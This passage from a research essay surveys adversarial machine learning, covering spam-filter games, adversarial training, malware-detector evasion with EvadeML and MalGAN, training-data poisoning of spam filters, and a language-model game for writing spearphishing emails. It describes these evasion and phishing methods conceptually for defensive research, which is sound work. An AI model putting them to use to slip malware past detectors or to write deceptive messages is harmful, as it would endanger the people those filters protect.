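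In the digit experiment, the learner took five gradient steps in each round. With only one step, the two methods were about equally robust. Balcan and colleagues found this surprising, but it follows from the mathematics. At any given weights, the loss on the altered data and the substituted objective have the same gradient, so the first step of each round is identical. The methods differ only when the learner keeps fitting attacks that are already out of date. Adversarial training of neural networks usually takes one step per batch of attacks, so the five-step result is less worrying there than for an email provider that refits its filter completely to last month's spam.

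### An attacker with the wrong loss

Mądry and colleagues' attacker maximises the learner's loss, but its real goal is to make the learner predict a wrong label. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that these aims can conflict. The usual loss for networks is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class.

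Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two altered photographs. For the first, the network gives 11% to the right class, 9% to one wrong class and 10% to each of the other eight, so it still classifies the photograph correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. For the second, it gives 49% to the right class and 51% to a wrong one, so it misclassifies the photograph, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first photograph and fails to cause an error.

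Cross-entropy still suits the learner, because it is an upper bound on the error, and lowering an upper bound limits the errors. Raising an upper bound guarantees nothing to the attacker. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin, which is positive exactly when the label is wrong:

minimise over θ: the average cross-entropy on the altered inputs xᵢ′

where each xᵢ′ maximises (highest score of a wrong class − score of the right class) within the limit

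The players now have different objective functions, so the game is formally non-zero-sum. Separating the objectives also avoids the mistake in Gao and colleagues' theorem, which used the margin for both players.

The algorithm, BETA, runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the most successful one. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks limited to 8/255 of the brightness range. The table gives accuracy for the best version of each network saved during training and for the final version. The attack is APGD, a stronger form of projected gradient descent.

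| Training method | Unaltered images, best | Attacked images, best | Attacked images, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 attack steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 attack steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 attack steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The best versions are about equally robust, so the new objective mainly prevents the decline in robustness late in training, which researchers call *robust overfitting*. Robey and colleagues blame that decline on the attacker's use of cross-entropy. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) instead attributes it to networks memorising, after the learner reduces the size of its training steps, features that the attacker can change. The comparison above can't settle which explanation is right, because BETA targets each of the nine wrong classes separately and may be a stronger attack.

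In tests on nine of the most robust trained networks available, BETA's accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that takes much longer to run. The most robust of the nine classified 70.7% of the attacked images correctly.

Robey and colleagues cite neither Dalvi nor Brückner, and their argument, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats in a chapter of the same name, differs from the one in the spam papers. Their two players want opposite things, and only the functions that stand in for errors differ. With two classes, as in spam filtering, the attacker's problem disappears, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and rises with it, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy also maximises the margin. Brückner and Scheffer use separate losses because the spammer's aims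 differ from the filter's, and that reason applies to any number of classes.

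## Why deep-learning robustness research seldom used the spam models

Researchers who study neural network robustness sometimes cite the spam games but seldom use them. For example, papers on adversarial training by Pinot and colleagues and by Meunier and colleagues cite the 2011 Stackelberg game, but neither models what an attacker earns. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 103 citations of the 2011 paper in April 2026, but that count doesn't separate out the papers about neural networks or those that do more than mention the game.

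Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty defence papers that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε, measured by a standard mathematical distance. They exempted the 2004 spam game from their criticism of these rules because it gives a realistic justification for limiting the attacker. Yet their 123 references include the 2004 paper but nothing by Lowd and Meek or by Brückner.

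Malware researchers drew more on the older work. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2004, 2011 and 2012 papers and treats worst-case training as the zero-sum case of a more general game. Image researchers seem to have neglected the older work most.

### Rediscovered attacks

In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers date adversarial machine learning from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep network. They date it from 2004, with the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues. By 2014 the field already had a workshop at NIPS (a leading machine-learning conference), a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and an annual security workshop, AISec.

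Biggio and Roli also list ideas that deep-learning researchers rediscovered. One is the surrogate attack, in which an attacker who can't see inside a classifier trains a copy of it and attacks the copy. Biggio, Roli and others described this attack in 2013, and deep-learning researchers later used the same idea to defeat a defence called distillation. The idea is older than Biggio and Roli suggest, since the spammer in the repeated game of 2004 also trained a copy of the filter on the labels the filter gave out.

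Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history because some of the overlooked work is their own, but anyone can check the dates. Their evidence is less useful for explaining what happened to the spam games, since their main examples of rediscovery are attacks. They also have doubts about Nash and Stackelberg games as defences.

Security researchers were also interested in problems other than evasion. In 2011, the year of the Stackelberg paper, Huang, Joseph and colleagues wrote in another paper called *Adversarial Machine Learning* that real spammers mostly disguised their messages, but that others had already studied this in detail. Huang's group found it more compelling to study attacks on the training data. In one such attack, a spammer sends mail containing a whole dictionary. After training on this mail, the filter treats ordinary words as evidence of spam and blocks so much legitimate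 mail that the user turns it off.

### A question without an attacker

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks learn, not to study security. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label the network gave it. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. The experiment involved no attacker seeking profit, so there were no attacker's costs to model.

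A spammer's only reasons to look for the smallest change to a message are to save effort or preserve the sales pitch. Biggio and Roli therefore argue that security tests should use an attacker who changes the input as much as the limit allows to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label.

This is the best-supported explanation for why deep-learning robustness research started separately from the spam work. Biggio and Roli give a version of it, as do Gilmer and colleagues. It doesn't explain why many later papers kept to small input changes and still left out the attacker's motives, even though they claimed that their defences improved security.

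### Easy to state, hard to measure

Ian Goodfellow helped introduce the distance limit in a paper with Shlens and Szegedy. He later reported, with Gilmer and other colleagues, that the limit began as a toy problem, chosen because it would be easy to evaluate. If a photograph shows a cat, every image within a small enough distance of it also shows a cat, so a researcher can label any number of altered images without asking anyone to look at them. Reworded spam is harder to score because somebody has to judge whether it would still sell the product.

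Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that such clear rules made follow-up research easier. A shared limit probably also made results easier to compare, though they don't say so. Laboratories can rank their defences against each other if they use the same ε, but not if they make different guesses about spammers' costs.

The rules were harder to apply than to state because finding the worst permitted change to a network's input is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore relied on approximate searches, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. By 2018, later work had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their papers reported. The 2011 game with a linear filter avoids this problem because a formula or a simple equation gives the sender's exact response.

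### Nobody knows the attacker's costs

Biggio and Roli object more directly to the spam games. They argue that adversarial learning, unlike a board game, has no agreed rules, and that real attackers may not want what the model assumes. They suggest comparing the model with observed attacks and correcting it. The email experiments support their concern, because Brückner and colleagues could not use old mail to estimate the weight on the spammer's changes.

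But the distance limit ε is also a guess about the attacker. In the 2004 "add words" scenario, the spammer could profitably add at most 19 words. That is also a distance limit, but it follows from assumptions about the spammer's business that someone could dispute or try to check. The limits used for images are meant to capture which changes a person wouldn't notice, and they do this badly. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, a viewer would barely notice a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, yet the change is usually large by these distance measures.

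One advantage of assuming the worst case is that the learner doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. The guarantee covers every aim the attacker might have, but only the changes that the limit permits. This advantage is probably part of the worst case's appeal, though that is an inference from the mathematics, not a reason stated in the papers.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the digit-recognition network of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They let an attacker change the background without limit, but not the pixels on or near the strokes of the digit. People could still read the digits, but the network got all of them wrong. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the network's weights or training data and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

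### Convexity, speed and venues

Tong and colleagues say that methods for solving these games directly need special structure, such as continuous features and differentiable functions. Meunier and colleagues raised a similar objection to the convex losses used in 2011. These are good reasons not to apply the theorems to neural networks, but they don't rule out penalizing the attacker for changing the input. Researchers used adversarial training without any guarantee of finding the best network, and a gradient search can subtract a penalty for changes as easily as it can enforce a limit on them.

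Biggio and Roli also say that the games scale poorly to large datasets with many features. This was a fair complaint in 2012, when one solver took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer adversarial training, which is also slow. If the attacker takes ten gradient steps for every step by the learner, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* presents a solver that handles tens of thousands of examples in seconds, but only for a linear predictor with squared error. It arrived long after deep-learning researchers had settled on other methods.

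Researchers could also protect linear filters with less computation than a game requires. If an attacker can move a message by a straight-line distance of up to ε, its score changes by at most ε‖w‖, where w is the filter's weight vector. A learner can therefore prepare for the worst case by penalising the length of w, which ordinary training often does anyway. If the attacker can instead shift every feature by up to ε, the matching penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights. Biggio and Roli credit Xu and colleagues with proving this kind of equivalence for linear support vector machines, and report that researchers have since used such penalties to approximate models that need more computation, including games. A simple penalty may thus give much of the same protection as a game in the linear setting, where the game's theorems hold.

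Where the spam papers were published can't explain much of why deep-learning researchers seldom used their models. The 2004 and 2011 papers came out at KDD, a data-mining conference, and much of the related work appeared at security workshops. But Brückner and Scheffer presented the first Nash prediction game at NIPS in 2009, and the 2012 version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, both of which deep-learning researchers read.

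### What the standard rules left out

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and could not find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past copy-detection software, but the viewers want the stream to get through and don't mind odd cropping or a large border. A spammer can write a message from scratch, as long as it still delivers the advertisement. Neither attacker starts from a random example and tries to stay close to it.

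Defence papers often describe an attacker who puts subtle marks on a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over would be much easier and would work every time. They compare the effort an attack takes with what it achieves, much as the spammer in the 2004 model does before disguising a message. They describe their scenarios as sketches, not full studies of the threats, so the paper is better evidence that researchers had not justified their rules than of how attackers usually behave.

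Tong and colleagues tested a related question, whether training a detector against an abstract attacker, who changes a list of features, protects it against an attacker who has to change a working file. They used three detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost classify a file by how its parts are connected. PDFRate uses the file's content and details such as its size, and they tested PDFRate with both numerical and yes-or-no features.

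The real attack was a program called EvadeML. It deletes, inserts and swaps parts of a PDF, runs the result in an isolated test environment to check that it is still malicious, and keeps the most promising versions for another round. The abstract attacker starts from the features x of a malicious file and chooses x′ to minimise

score(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

This is essentially the linear-loss data generator of 2011, which was also rewarded for a low score and penalized for squared distance. With yes-or-no features, the squared distance is the number of features changed, so every change adds the same penalty. The experiment therefore tests the kind of penalty used in the spam games as well as the general practice of working with features.

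Tong and colleagues repeatedly attacked each detector, added the disguised files that got past it to its training data, and retrained it. They then ran EvadeML on 100 held-out malicious files. The table gives the share of these files that EvadeML could not get past the detector.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on abstract attacks | Abstract attacks, essential features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
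|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Training on the abstract attacks worked well for PDFRate but left large gaps in the robustness of the two structure-based detectors. It also made Hidost catch noticeably less ordinary malware at false positive rates below 1%, which did not happen when Hidost was retrained on EvadeML.

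For the fourth column, Tong and colleagues added a little knowledge about malware. They deleted or replaced the parts of malicious files one at a time and checked whether each file still did harm. This identified a few *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack. SL2013 had 8 among its 6,087 features, and Hidost had 7 among 961. Most concerned embedded JavaScript or the instructions that run when someone opens the file. Forbidding the abstract attacker to change these features closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost.

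In the 2004 game, a conserved feature would have an infinite transformation cost. The model allows this, but Brückner and Scheffer's single squared distance does not. The PDF results suggest that this simplification can leave out something important. Tong and colleagues think the same approach might work for spam, where the conserved feature could be the presence of a link or an attachment.

### How a detailed model can mislead

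One objection to a more detailed model is that it gives the learner more to get wrong. In the small game with strict and tolerant filters, a learner that misjudged the spammer's costs got a payoff of 1, when the strict filter would have guaranteed 2.

Tong and colleagues also found evidence for this reply. EvadeML is a real attack, so a detector retrained on it has a very accurate picture of one attacker. They exposed these detectors to MalGAN, a neural network that disguises malware by adding harmless features. In most cases the detectors caught none of the disguised examples. Detectors trained on abstract attacks with the conserved features fixed caught all of them. (MalGAN produced lists of features and not working files, though adding the matching objects to a PDF should be possible.)

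Another attack hid the conserved features by writing their names in hexadecimal code, which PDFRate's feature extractor didn't recognise. A detector that used only conserved features then caught none of the malicious files. The version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features still caught 98% of them if it had been trained against an abstract attacker that couldn't change the conserved features. Knowing the limits on what attackers can do seems to have helped more than having an exact model of one attack. However, this evidence comes from one file format and one method of retraining, and Tong and colleagues did not compare the result with a strict worst-case defence.

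Worst-case training can also be misleading. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made more mistakes on unaltered inputs than an undefended network. An attacker who submits ordinary inputs until one is misclassified would therefore do better against those defences than against the undefended network. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a higher error rate on ordinary data should count as a loss of security.

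Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors here, arguing that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He thinks a designer should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how the system will be used. The paper includes an example with three image classifiers. On the accuracies reported at the time, one defended classifier was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice, however common attacks were. Goodfellow also defends work on small changes to inputs as basic research that may help security later.

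### Where cost-based games are used now

Games in which a defender commits first are used in practice, but mostly outside machine learning. *Adversarial AI* (Vorobeychik, 2016) gives examples from homeland security and sustainability, where a defender assigns limited protection to a set of assets and an attacker then chooses a target. Vorobeychik argues that the order of moves is the important idea and carries over to adversarial machine learning, private data sharing and vaccine design. A security agency can list its assets and estimate the harm from losing each, but an email provider can't list every way a spammer could rewrite a message.

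People who work on malware detection use some of the same reasoning without solving a game. Gilmer and colleagues say that companies often deploy detectors they expect a determined attacker to fool, in places where attackers have little financial reason to try. They add that a flawed detector can still be worth having if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change. Kantarcioglu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier about choosing features for spam filters.

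Work on costly changes to data also continues in strategic classification, which studies people who alter their data to get a better decision, such as loan approval. The 2026 solver paper lists spam filtering, malware detection and strategic reporting as settings for the Stackelberg prediction game.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) applies a Stackelberg game to email again, this time to spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person. The sender chooses a prompt, which a language model uses to write the message. The recipient, also represented by a language model with its own prompt, reads the message and decides what to do. Unlike in the 2011 game, the sender moves first, because the recipient sees the message before acting.

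Zhu drops the assumption that the leader knows the follower's costs and way of thinking. The sender instead picks a *conjecture*, a simplified model of how the recipient responds to each message. An equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

- The sender's prompt is the best one if the conjecture is right.
- The conjecture is as close to the recipient's actual behaviour as any model the sender is considering.

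Suppose the sender believes that 30% of recipients will click on a message about an unpaid invoice and 10% on one about a missed delivery. It sends the invoice message, and 30% click, as it expected. If the sender learns only from the messages it sends, it may never discover that 50% would have clicked on the delivery message. An equilibrium of this kind can therefore rest on a false belief that neither player has reason to correct.

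The new game also has the old problem of ties. If opening a message and ignoring it are equally good for the recipient, one best prompt may lead it to open the message and another to ignore it, with very different results for the sender. Zhu's statement that all of the recipient's best prompts lead to the same behaviour is therefore not true in general. Brückner and Scheffer dealt with ties by having the leader expect the worse outcome.

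The spearphishing example has no email filter as a player. It shows how a sender could use the framework to write more persuasive messages, and Zhu takes it as a sign that defences are needed. A filter designer using the model would have to add the filter as a third player, and would again need to estimate how much the sender loses by rewriting a message. Language models probably reduce that loss, since they can reword a sales pitch many times with little effort and little change in meaning.
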